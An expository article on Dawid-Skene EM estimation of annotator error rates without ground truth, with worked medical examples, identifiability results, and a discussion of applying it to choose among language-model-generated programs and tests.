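# Dawid-Skene estimation of annotator reliability, and whether it works for a coder and a tester that check each other

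## What is being estimated, and from what

Dawid-Skene estimation is a statistical method for categorizing items when nobody can check the answers. Several annotators label the same items, and some of their labels conflict. The method uses only the pattern of agreement and disagreement to estimate the right label for each item and, at the same time, how often each annotator is right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records with an iterative procedure called EM, even though the records contain errors and the patient's true response is not available.

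The same situation arises outside hospitals. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* mentions that the model has been used to classify astronomical images and to measure the error rates of bioinformatics algorithms. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) describes an open contest in detecting DNA mutations. Entrants receive the predictions of more than 100 classifiers on more than 100,000 instances. Different laboratories built the classifiers, each using its own methods and data. The entrants have to combine the predictions without any correct answers to calibrate against.

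### Majority voting

A natural first approach is to label each item by majority vote, then score each annotator against those labels. This works well when the annotators are decent and equally good. For example, if three doctors are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is correct about 90% of the time.

If one doctor is right 95% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, the majority is correct in about 82% of cases. This is well below the best doctor's own accuracy, because the two weaker doctors can outvote the best one. Trusting the best doctor would fix this, but it requires knowing which doctor that is. Walter and Irwig, in *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk*, reviewed methods for this sort of clinical data and concluded that error rates can be estimated without a definitive classification under certain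 conditions. They point out that assuming one observer is always right, such as a senior clinician compared with junior students, biases the error rates of everyone else. If the senior is right 90% of the time and a student is always right, the student will appear to be wrong in one case out of ten. They consider comparison with the majority opinion useful when there are many observers. In a panel of three, each observer's own vote makes up a third of the standard used to judge that observer.

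Voting also cannot account for bias, a tendency to err in one direction.

### The terms

Suppose three doctors read the chest X-rays of 1,000 patients and mark each one "pneumonia" or "clear". An *item* is anything that needs a label, here one patient's X-ray. An *annotator* is anything that labels items, such as a doctor, a laboratory test or a piece of software. The *latent label* is the item's true label, which the model treats as unknown and infers, for example that patient 17 has pneumonia. *Ground truth* is a correct label from a source other than the annotators, such as a later laboratory culture that settles the diagnosis. *Prevalence* is the share of items that truly belong to a class. If 200 of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia, its prevalence is 0.2.

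An annotator's accuracy takes more than one number to describe. An annotator's *confusion matrix* gives the probability of each answer for each true label. For a doctor who answers either "pneumonia" or "clear", the matrix has two rows, one for patients with pneumonia and one for patients without it, and each row has two entries. Each row sums to one, so two numbers determine the whole matrix. These are *sensitivity*, the probability that the doctor answers "pneumonia" when the patient has it, and *specificity*, the probability that the doctor answers "clear" when the patient does not. A doctor with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.5 catches nearly every case but raises a false alarm for half of the healthy patients.

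With prevalence at 0.2, this nervous doctor is right only about 60% of the time and looks like a poor voter. But the doctor is 25 times as likely to answer "clear" for a healthy patient as for a sick one (0.5 against 0.02), so that answer nearly settles the case. Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that biased annotators can have low accuracy and low agreement with their colleagues, yet provide a lot of information about the true label. By contrast, an annotator who answers "pneumonia" 90% of the time whatever the X-ray shows provides no information, but counts as much as anyone else in a majority vote.

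Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which the majority vote picks the category less likely to be correct. Categories 1 and 2 have prevalences of 0.2 and 0.8. Two of the three annotators answer "category 1" and the third answers "category 2".

| | Answer given | Probability of that answer if the truth is 1 | Probability of that answer if the truth is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
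| Annotator B | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Annotator C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the entries in each column together, and then by the category's prevalence, gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768 for category 2. Dividing each by their sum gives category 1 a probability of 0.11, although it won the vote two to one. Its low prevalence is only part of the reason. If the two categories were equally common, category 2 would still be about twice as likely, because C rarely answers "2" by mistake while A and B often answer "1" by mistake.

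Multiplying down the columns is legitimate only under *conditional independence*: once the true label is fixed, one annotator's error gives no information about another's. For two annotators this means

P(A's answer and B's answer | true label) = P(A's answer | true label) × P(B's answer | true label).

Under conditional independence, two doctors who each miss 10% of pneumonia cases will both miss 1% of them. Across all patients, the doctors' answers are still correlated, because both tend to answer "pneumonia" when a patient has it. The assumption is that the patient's condition is the only reason for this correlation.

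That assumption is also why agreement counts as evidence of accuracy. Jaffe and colleagues explain that an annotator who guesses at random has zero correlation with every other annotator, so a high correlation between two annotators strongly suggests that both are accurate, unless both are adversarial. This reasoning fails if the two doctors learned from the same teacher to overlook the same faint shadow, because they would then agree most reliably on the cases they both get wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter report that in a project to mark names in text, annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names, which increased how often they agreed on a wrong answer.

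The calculation in the table took the confusion matrices and the prevalence as given, but in Dawid and Skene's problem both are unknown. Measuring each annotator's reliability requires the correct labels, which in turn have to be inferred using that reliability.

### Solutions and tests from one language model

Software now has a similar problem. A *solution* is a candidate program for a stated problem, and language models can easily write many of them. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported results for one version of Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 hand-written Python problems. A single attempt was correct 33.5% of the time, but for 77.4% of the problems at least one attempt in a hundred was correct. The difficulty was picking out a correct solution without tests, which take a lot of work to write by hand.

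They therefore had the same language model write the tests as well. A *test* is an input together with an expected output, such as 3 and 9 for the problem "return the square of a number". The model predicts the expected output, just as it predicts the code, so it may write a test with input 3 and expected output 6, which a correct program will fail.

The next step is to run every solution on every test and record the results in a table, the *pass matrix*, with a 1 where a solution passes a test and a 0 where it fails. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses about 200 solutions and 500 tests per problem, so each matrix has around 100,000 entries. Methods that work from the pass matrix alone use neither the text of the programs nor any verified answer.

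Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, give a small example for the problem "return the sum of a and b", with four solutions and five tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Solution 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Solution 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Solution 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Majority voting here means giving each test one vote and choosing the solution that passes the most tests. Solutions 1 and 2 are correct, but this method selects solution 3, which is wrong. Solution 3 wins only because it passes tests 4 and 5, which both have wrong expected outputs.

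Removing the bad tests first would help, but the votes do not show which tests are bad either. Two of the four solutions pass test 1, which is correct, and two pass test 4, which is not. In this framework, a test is correct if the correct solutions pass it. So if solutions 1 and 2 are correct, tests 1 to 3 are correct too, but if solution 3 is the correct one instead, tests 2 to 5 are correct and test 1 is wrong. The table is consistent with both readings. Selection rules such as CodeT and B4 choose between them by adding assumptions, for instance about how rarely two wrong programs behave identically.

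Tests are used to judge solutions, but a test is known to be right only if a correct solution passes it. Sun and colleagues describe this as a circular dependency in which code and tests each need the other to be reliable, but neither is guaranteed to be. Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, also treats both programs and tests as uncertain, and distinguishes stronger agreement within the matrix from stronger evidence that the chosen program is right.

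The circularity between coder and tester matters for training because reinforcement learning on code usually rewards a model for passing tests that are human-curated or derived from reference solutions, and *ZeroCoder*, by Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), identifies the cost and scarcity of both kinds as a bottleneck. It also matters for checking code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by Cuadron and Gupta (2026), found that coding agents treat passing their own tests as proof that the work is finished, although those tests can miss errors, and that the agents judge finished code correctly only 53% of the time.

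Testing code closely resembles the doctors' case. Each solution is an item whose latent label is "correct" or "incorrect", and each test is an annotator whose pass counts as a vote for "correct". A test with a wrong expected output is then an annotator with a bad confusion matrix, which is what the Dawid-Skene model was built to estimate. The large difference is that a single language model often writes both the solutions and the tests, whereas the doctors did not create the patients. As a precaution, *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), a study of generated programs for industrial controllers, had the model write its tests first and hid them while it wrote the code. The study notes that a shared misunderstanding of the specification can still appear in both.

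The question is whether the method that infers annotators' error rates from their agreements can also identify correct programs and tests when one language model writes both and no verified answers exist. One position is that it can. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid-Skene model to the outputs of several generated programs to decide which program to trust. Another position is that shared mistakes make the method fail. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) find that faulty code and the tests a model writes for it can be wrong in mutually consistent ways. A third position is that the method works if it is given either a few verified labels (Fan and colleagues use about ten) or an explicit model of which annotators err together. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) develop such a model for language models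 that act as judges in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*.

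## The Dawid-Skene model and its EM algorithm

All three positions start from a method that Dawid and Skene devised for a small medical problem. Five anaesthetists read a standard form about each of 45 patients and assigned the patient's health before surgery to one of four classes. The first anaesthetist read every form three times, several weeks apart, and the other four read each form once. This gave seven labels per patient, or 315 in total. There was no record of the correct classes.

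Dawid and Skene estimated the error rates by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed labels most probable. To find these values, they used expectation-maximization (EM), a general procedure for problems with missing data that Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) had set out two years earlier. Here the missing data are the true classes. Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" way of getting the estimates.

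*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* fits the same model to the same data with newer software. It estimates that about 38% of the patients are in class 1, 41% in class 2, 14% in class 3 and 8% in class 4. It also estimates that all five anaesthetists are fairly accurate and that most of their errors are off by one class.

### The likelihood

The model has two sets of parameters: the prevalence πₖ of each class k, and the confusion matrix θⱼ of each annotator j, in which the entry θⱼ(k, l) belongs to true class k and answer l. If yᵢⱼ stands for annotator j's answer on item i, the probability of all the labels together is

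P(labels | π, θ) = ∏ᵢ ( ∑ₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) ).

For one item and one possible class k, the inner product multiplies the probabilities of the annotators' answers, which conditional independence permits. The factor πₖ weights this product by how common class k is. The item's true class is unknown, so the formula adds up the results for all the classes. The outer product multiplies across items, assuming that one patient's class and labels are independent of another's.

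In the earlier example with answers 1, 1 and 2, the two products were 0.00975 and 0.0768. Their sum, 0.08655, is the probability that a randomly chosen item receives exactly those three answers. The likelihood is the product of such sums, one for each item, and the best parameters are those that maximize it.

### The algorithm step by step

If we knew the true classes, we could estimate a confusion matrix by counting. For example, if 20 patients belong to class 2 and an anaesthetist put 17 of them there, the estimate for that entry is 17/20, or 0.85. If we instead knew the confusion matrices and prevalences, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each class for every patient. EM alternates between these two calculations, using the latest result of each as the input to the other. The symbol μᵢₖ denotes the current probability that item i belongs to class k.

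1. **Start.** Set μᵢₖ to the share of item i's labels that are k. A patient with five labels of 3 and two labels of 4 starts at 5/7 for class 3 and 2/7 for class 4.
2. **M-step (maximization).** Estimate the parameters by counting, with each item counted fractionally. The prevalence πₖ is the average of μᵢₖ over all items. The entry θⱼ(k, l) is the sum of μᵢₖ over the items that annotator j labelled l, divided by the sum of μᵢₖ over all the items that annotator j labelled.
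3. **E-step (expectation).** Apply Bayes' rule with the new parameters. For each class k, compute πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ), then divide by the total over all classes to get the new μᵢₖ.
4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

The likelihood can never fall from one round to the next. To see why, take a single item and write aₖ for πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ), so that the item contributes ln ∑ₖ aₖ to the log-likelihood. For any probabilities μₖ that sum to one, Jensen's inequality gives

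ln ∑ₖ aₖ ≥ ∑ₖ μₖ ln(aₖ / μₖ),

with equality when μₖ is proportional to aₖ. The E-step chooses exactly those μₖ, which makes the two sides equal. The M-step then keeps the μₖ fixed and makes the right-hand side, added up over all items, as large as possible. The left-hand side can't be smaller than the right, so it must rise at least as much. The M-step is easy because the logarithm on the right turns the products into sums, and those sums are largest when the parameters equal the weighted proportions in step 2.

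### One iteration by hand

Three doctors, Ames, Boyd and Cruz, each read 100 chest X-rays and answer 1 for pneumonia or 0 for clear. Half of the patients have pneumonia. Ames is right 90% of the time and the other two 60% of the time, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. The counts below are what these doctors would produce on average. EM uses only these counts.

| Ames, Boyd, Cruz | X-rays | Share of votes for pneumonia | Probability after one iteration | Probability at convergence |
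|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 17 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 12 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 12 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 9 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 17 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The first M-step uses the vote shares as weights. The 17 X-rays with three pneumonia votes count in full, the 33 with two votes count two thirds each, and the 33 with one vote count one third each. The total is 17 + 22 + 11 = 50 out of 100 X-rays, so the estimated prevalence is 0.5.

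Ames answered 1 on X-rays with a total weight of 17 + 8 + 8 + 3 = 36, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 36/50, or 0.72. Boyd's total is 17 + 8 + 6 + 4 = 35, so Boyd's sensitivity is 0.70, as is Cruz's. The table is symmetric between the two classes, so each doctor's specificity equals their sensitivity.

The E-step now recomputes the probability of pneumonia for the nine X-rays on which Ames alone answered "pneumonia". The product for pneumonia is 0.5 × 0.72 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0324. The product for clear is 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0686. The probability of pneumonia is therefore 0.0324 / 0.1010, or 0.32, so clear is still more probable than Ames's answer.

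However, Ames now has a slightly higher estimated accuracy, because Ames was in the minority on 18 X-rays, while Boyd and Cruz were each in the minority on 24. The second M-step widens the gap, because the label probabilities now favour Ames's answers slightly more. Ames's estimated accuracy stays at 0.72 and the other two drop to 0.68. On the eleventh iteration, the probability that Ames is right when both colleagues disagree passes one half. The estimates eventually settle at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the values that generated the table.

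EM converges slowly here. After 100 iterations the estimate for Ames is still below 0.87, and close to the solution each iteration removes only about 0.4% of the remaining error. Boyd and Cruz agree only slightly more often than they would by chance, so the data contain little information about how weak they are. Stopping early would give accuracy estimates that are too similar.

### Why the result differs from voting

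The final estimates give the probability of pneumonia when Ames reports it and Boyd and Cruz do not. Ames's answer multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each of the other two answers multiplies them by 0.4/0.6. The prevalences are equal and cancel out, so the odds are 9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, which is a probability of 0.8. Majority voting labels about 79 of the 100 X-rays correctly. The model's label always matches Ames's, and 90 of its labels are correct.

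Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote. Ames's vote has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. The other two votes each have a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41, so even together they cannot outvote Ames.

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, give the general formula for two classes. The log-odds that an item is positive equal a constant plus the sum of the weights of all the annotators who answered "positive". Each annotator's weight is

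ln(sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)) + ln(specificity / (1 − specificity)).

The constant accounts for prevalence and for the evidence that a "negative" answer from each annotator provides. The nervous doctor from earlier, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.5, has a weight of ln 49 + ln 1 = 3.89. A doctor who is right 87.5% of the time on both kinds of patient has the same weight. The annotator who answers "pneumonia" 90% of the time regardless of the X-ray has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1, so the two terms cancel and the weight is zero. An annotator who does worse than chance has a negative weight, so a "pneumonia" answer from that annotator lowers the model's estimate of the probability of pneumonia.

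With more than two classes, one weight per annotator is no longer enough, because an answer can be strong evidence about one class and weak evidence about another. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project in which crowd workers chose the dictionary sense of the verb "help" in different sentences. When one worker chose sense 1, the true sense was often 6. A weighted vote would count that answer towards sense 1, but the worker's confusion matrix makes it evidence for sense 6.

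### Starting points, local maxima and zeros

EM increases the likelihood step by step, and it can stop at a local maximum, where the likelihood is higher than at any nearby point but not the highest overall. Raykar and colleagues start from the vote shares and suggest running the algorithm from several starting points to reduce this risk.

EM fails if every X-ray starts with the natural-looking probability of 0.5 for each class. The M-step then estimates that each doctor answers "pneumonia" equally often in both classes, because both classes contain the same X-rays with the same weights. Under these estimates the answers carry no information about the class, so the E-step returns 0.5 for every X-ray again. *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting* (Zhao, Boyett and colleagues, 2011) identifies this kind of uninformative start as a saddle point of the Dawid-Skene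 method. Starting from the reverse of the vote shares is worse, because it leads to a solution that exchanges the two classes and fits the table just as well.

A small set of verified labels can also initialize EM. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines the answers of two language models that classify code comments. It uses 400 human labels to set the initial prevalences and confusion matrices, then runs EM for at most 100 iterations.

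The model can also have too many parameters for a small sample. Five annotators and four classes require 60 free entries in the confusion matrices and three free prevalences, so Dawid and Skene were estimating 63 parameters from 45 patients. They cautioned that with so many parameters it would be naive to expect the large-sample guarantees of maximum likelihood to hold. Zhao and colleagues point out that most of the published class probabilities for the patients are exactly 0 or 1, which is hard to believe given how often the anaesthetists disagreed.

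Patient 36 received four labels of 3 and three labels of 4. Dawid and Skene's solution gives this patient a 100% probability of class 4. It also places patient 2 in class 4, although five of that patient's seven labels were 3.

This happened because of anaesthetist 2's labels. The solution puts only patients 2, 11 and 36 in class 4, and these are exactly the patients anaesthetist 2 labelled 4. Anaesthetist 2 gave a 3 to all five patients that the solution places in class 3, so the estimated probability that anaesthetist 2 answers 4 for a class 3 patient is zero. The E-step multiplies the probabilities of all the labels a patient received, so this zero rules out class 3 for patients 2 and 36, whatever the other anaesthetists answered. The next M-step counts both patients as class 4 and estimates the same zero again.

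EM estimated that anaesthetist 2 always labels class 4 patients correctly, from only three patients, of whom only patient 11 was labelled 4 by every anaesthetist. This estimate may be the best fit to the 315 labels, but it is weak evidence of how reliable anaesthetist 2 is.

Dawid and Skene treated the three readings by anaesthetist 1 as independent evidence, but a doctor who misreads a form once is likely to misread it the same way a few weeks later. *BayesPath* (2026) deals with a similar case, in which one AI component looks at several views of a tissue slide and votes on the organ each time, by scaling the votes for each slide down so that together they count as one. Without any correct labels, its version of EM still recovered the component's main confusions, such as reading heart as muscle.

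### Bayesian versions

The usual remedy for the zeros is to add a *prior*, a statement of which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data. The standard prior for confusion matrices is a Dirichlet distribution, which works roughly like adding imaginary labels to the counts. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* describes software that adds eight imaginary labels to each row of each matrix, 60% of them correct. With four classes, each row gets 4.8 correct labels and about 1.07 for each possible mistake.

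For the five patients in class 3, the estimated probability that anaesthetist 2 answers 4 becomes 1.07/13, or about 0.08, instead of zero. A label of 4 then counts against class 3 without ruling it out. In the software's Bayesian fit, patient 2 has a 98% probability of class 3. Patient 36 also moves to class 3, and patients 12 and 38 move from class 3 to class 2. So two reasonable ways of fitting the same model give different classes for four of the 45 patients, and there are no verified classes to show which is right.

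Zhao and colleagues instead propose dropping the shared prevalences and estimating separate class probabilities for each patient, which gives patient 36 a 73% probability of class 3. Their method agrees with the Bayesian fit about patients 2 and 36 but not about patient 3, whose labels were four 2s and three 1s. It splits the probability evenly between classes 1 and 2, while the Bayesian fit gives class 2 a 60% probability.

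EM returns a single best value for each parameter and calculates the class probabilities as if those values were certain. Bayesian sampling methods, which also use a prior, account for uncertainty more fully by drawing many plausible sets of parameters and averaging over them. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, fitted a model of this kind and included the anaesthetists' data among their examples. They warn against completely flat priors on the error rates, because labels alone may leave very different sets of error rates equally plausible. Carpenter (2011) extended the approach to crowdsourcing projects in which each annotator labels only some of the items, and added a hierarchical prior, which assumes that the annotators' error rates come from a common distribution. The estimate for someone who has labelled ten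 items therefore also depends on the other annotators' labels.

Another way to cope with few data is to simplify the confusion matrix. One version of the model assumes that, for a given true class, all wrong answers are equally likely. This ignores the fact that most of the anaesthetists' errors are one class off. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* compares this version with the full matrices by how well each predicts patients left out of the fit. The paper describes the simplified version as slightly preferable, but in its reported results the full matrices do better by 11.7 units of log-probability, with a standard error of 3.2, so estimating the pattern of errors improved prediction even with 45 patients.

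### Items that differ in difficulty

The model assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same for every item in a class. Raykar and colleagues admit that this is not quite true of radiologists, because some are better at spotting certain kinds of tumour and almost all will recognize an advanced cancer.

Differences in difficulty also break conditional independence. Suppose half of all pneumonia cases are obvious and no doctor misses them, while each doctor independently misses 40% of the other half. Each doctor then misses 20% of cases overall. If two doctors' errors were independent across all cases, both would miss the same 4% of cases. Here both miss the same 8%, because all their misses fall in the hard half. Their errors are correlated even though neither doctor influenced the other.

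*Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) adds difficulty to the model directly. In this version, known as GLAD, annotator j labels item i correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−αⱼβᵢ)),

where αⱼ is the annotator's ability and βᵢ, which is always positive, measures how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1, but only 62% of the time on an item with β = 0.25. As β approaches zero, everyone is reduced to guessing. A negative ability describes an annotator who tends to give the wrong answer. EM estimates the abilities, the difficulties and the labels together, and the method beat majority voting on both simulated and real data. Its weakness is that a single ability score cannot represent bias. Passonneau and Carpenter object to this omission because they consider biases critical for estimating the true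 labels.

Raykar and colleagues replace the shared prevalence with a classifier that predicts each item's label from its features, such as measurements from a medical image. Each M-step retrains the classifier on the current probabilities, and each E-step combines the classifier's predictions with the annotators' labels. The labels on one image can then affect the estimate for another with similar measurements, even if different radiologists labelled them. The radiologists' error rates still do not vary with the item.

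More recent work suggests that the model should include item difficulty. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) found that goodness-of-fit tests reject the original Dawid-Skene model but do not reject a version that lets items vary in difficulty. The extra parameters make the estimates of annotator accuracy less certain, because an annotator with many correct labels may be skilled or may have had easy items.

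### A comparison with voting on human labels

Passonneau and Carpenter tested the original model on human labels. They took 45 English words with about 1,000 sentences each and asked crowd workers which dictionary sense the word had in each sentence. The 228 workers supplied up to 25 labels per sentence. Trained students had already labelled most of the same sentences, usually one student per sentence.

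The model and majority voting gave noticeably different estimates of how common some senses were. For the verb "add", the model estimated that sense 1 accounts for 51% of uses, well below the share from majority voting. It also estimated that the workers were 90% accurate on sense 1, but only 29% accurate on sense 6 and 19% on sense 7. The model could correct for these differences in accuracy, which majority voting ignored.

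The model also assigned a probability to every label. For 42 of the 45 words, 80% of the inferred labels had a probability above 0.99. The labels cost $0.33 per sentence, compared with $0.70 for the students' labels.

Those probabilities depend on the assumption that workers err independently. If 25 workers, each right 70% of the time, split 15 to 10 on a question with two equally common answers, the model gives the majority answer odds of (0.7/0.3)⁵, or a probability of 98.6%. If the 15 share a misunderstanding, that figure is far too high. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that confidence intervals should be wider when answers are correlated.

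The comparison with the students did not favour the model either, because their labels matched the crowd's most popular answer consistently more often than they matched the model's. Passonneau and Carpenter still prefer the model's labels, arguing that a student's label provided no more information than a crowd worker's and that the model combines many workers. That is a reasonable argument for using many labels, but it does not show that the model's corrections to the vote were right. The experiment could not settle that because it had no reliable set of correct answers.

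The verb "meet" shows that a whole crowd can share a bias. In 19% of cases, the students chose the sense "fill or meet a want or need", while most of the workers' votes went to "satisfy a condition or restriction". The model's estimates mostly matched the workers' choice. The next version of the dictionary dropped the sense that the workers preferred.

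## When agreement is enough to determine accuracy

EM produces accuracy estimates from any table of labels, even when many different sets of accuracies would fit the table equally well. An accuracy is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the same kind would leave only one possible value for it.

Agreement between only two annotators is usually not enough to determine their accuracy. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of yes/no items, and each is equally accurate on both classes. A could be right 90% of the time and B 80%, but the same agreement rate would result if A were right 98% of the time and B 75%, or if A were always right and B were right 74% of the time. Collecting more items would measure the agreement rate more precisely without showing which of these is true.

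### Three annotators

A third annotator, C, makes the accuracies identifiable. Two annotators agree on a yes/no item when both are right or both are wrong. If A is right with probability p_A and B with probability p_B, conditional independence gives their agreement rate as

q_AB = p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B).

Doubling this and subtracting one gives a simple product:

2q_AB − 1 = (2p_A − 1)(2p_B − 1).

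We define d as 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect annotator, 0 for one who tosses a coin, and −1 for one who is always wrong. The formula does not depend on prevalence because each annotator is equally accurate on both classes.

Suppose the three accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the d values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The annotators then agree at these rates:

| Pair | Agreement rate q | 2q − 1 |
|---|---|---|
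| A and B | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| A and C | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| B and C | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Someone who sees only the agreement rates can calculate all three accuracies. Multiplying the A–B entry by the A–C entry gives d_A² d_B d_C, and dividing by the B–C entry leaves d_A². Here, d_A² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so d_A is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives d_B² = 0.36 and d_C² = 0.16, so B's accuracy is 0.8 and C's is 0.7.

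The formula also solves the earlier example of Ames, Boyd and Cruz, in which EM had not reached the answer after 100 iterations. Ames agrees with each colleague on 58 of the 100 X-rays, and Boyd and Cruz agree with each other on 52. This gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which again means an accuracy of 0.9 for Ames.

Every step relies on conditional independence. If B and C share mistakes, they agree more often than their accuracies alone would predict, and the formula gives wrong accuracy estimates for all three annotators.

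### How many items this takes

Agreement rates measured on a limited number of items contain sampling error. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) shows how this error carries over to the estimated accuracies. For annotator A, the paper's method gives a standard error of about 0.79/√n, where n is the number of items. With 100 items, the estimate is 0.9 with a standard error of 0.08. Checking A against 100 verified labels would give a standard error of 0.03. Estimating A's accuracy from agreement therefore takes about seven times as many items as estimating it from verified labels with the same precision.

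Estimating an annotator's accuracy takes many more items when the other annotators are weak. Ames is as accurate as A, but Ames's colleagues are right only 60% of the time, and the standard error for Ames is about 4.9/√n. Reducing it to 0.08 takes about 3,800 X-rays, compared with about 100 items for A.

This happens because the formula divides by a small number. Suppose the doctors read 1,000 X-rays, and Boyd and Cruz agree on 510 of them instead of the expected 520. Chance alone typically moves this count by about 16. The formula then gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.02 = 1.28, which would mean Ames is right 107% of the time.

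A better algorithm can't remove the need for more items. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, prove a lower bound that applies to every method of estimating accuracy from the labels. The number of items needed to estimate every annotator's d to within ε has to grow in proportion to 1/(a⁴ε²). Here a² comes from multiplying the d values of the best pair of colleagues available for judging each annotator, then taking the smallest of these products. Since a² is 0.24 for A, B and C and 0.04 for the doctors, the doctors need about 36 times as many items.

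Bonald and Combes also propose a method, *triangular estimation*, that nearly achieves this bound. It applies the three-way formula to each annotator, using the two other annotators whose answers are most strongly correlated with each other. The method needs no iteration and can update its estimates as new labels arrive.

### Different error rates for the two classes

Most annotators are not equally accurate on both classes, so each needs a sensitivity and a specificity. With the prevalence, R annotators then have 2R + 1 unknowns. To see how much information the labels contain, count the possible patterns of answers. Three annotators can answer a yes/no item in eight ways, and the shares of the eight patterns sum to one, so seven of them are free to vary. In general there are 2^R − 1 free shares. Walter and Irwig compare the two counts:

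| Annotators | Unknowns | Free shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

With two classes, two annotators have five unknowns but only three free shares, the independent proportions of items that receive each combination of labels. Researchers with only two annotators have made up for the missing information with assumptions, for example that neither annotator ever raises a false alarm, or that they already know both error rates of one annotator. With three annotators, there are seven unknowns and seven free shares. Three is also the minimum when there are more classes. With four classes, three annotators have 39 unknowns and 63 free shares.

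*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) shows how to calculate the unknowns directly. From here on, d means sensitivity + specificity − 1, which equals 2p − 1 when sensitivity and specificity are equal. The prevalence is π, and answers are coded 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The calculation has three steps.

1. Compute the covariance of each pair, which is the share of items that both annotators mark positive minus the product of their individual shares. It equals π(1 − π) d_A d_B. The three-way formula then gives each annotator's d multiplied by √(π(1 − π)).
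2. Compute the three-way covariance, the average product of the three annotators' deviations from their own mean answers. It equals π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) d_A d_B d_C. Comparing it with the results of step 1 gives π, and then each d.
3. Use each annotator's overall share of positive answers, m, to separate the two error rates. Sensitivity is m + (1 − π)d and specificity is 1 − m + πd.

We can try this on data from Walter and Irwig, in which three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs. Reader 1 reported it in 88 men, reader 2 in 116 and reader 3 in 85. Readers 1 and 2 both reported it in 46 men, readers 1 and 3 in 53, readers 2 and 3 in 45, and all three in 34.

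Readers 1 and 2 both marked 2.72% of the men. If their answers were unrelated, they would both have marked 0.36%, so their covariance is 0.0272 − 0.0036 = 0.0236. The other two covariances are 0.0287 for readers 1 and 3 and 0.0232 for readers 2 and 3. The three-way formula gives √(0.0236 × 0.0287 / 0.0232) = 0.171 for reader 1. Step 2 gives a prevalence π of 0.054, so √(π(1 − π)) is 0.227 and reader 1's d is 0.171/0.227 = 0.754. By step 3, reader 1's sensitivity is 0.052 + 0.946 × 0.754 = 0.765. This matches the value Walter and Irwig obtained by maximum likelihood.

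| | False alarms | Missed cases | Standard error of missed cases | Missed cases if the majority were always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 1.1% | 23.5% | 11.2 points | 14.5% |
| Reader 2 | 3.5% | 35.6% | 17.1 points | 25.0% |
| Reader 3 | 1.0% | 25.1% | 11.9 points | 15.8% |

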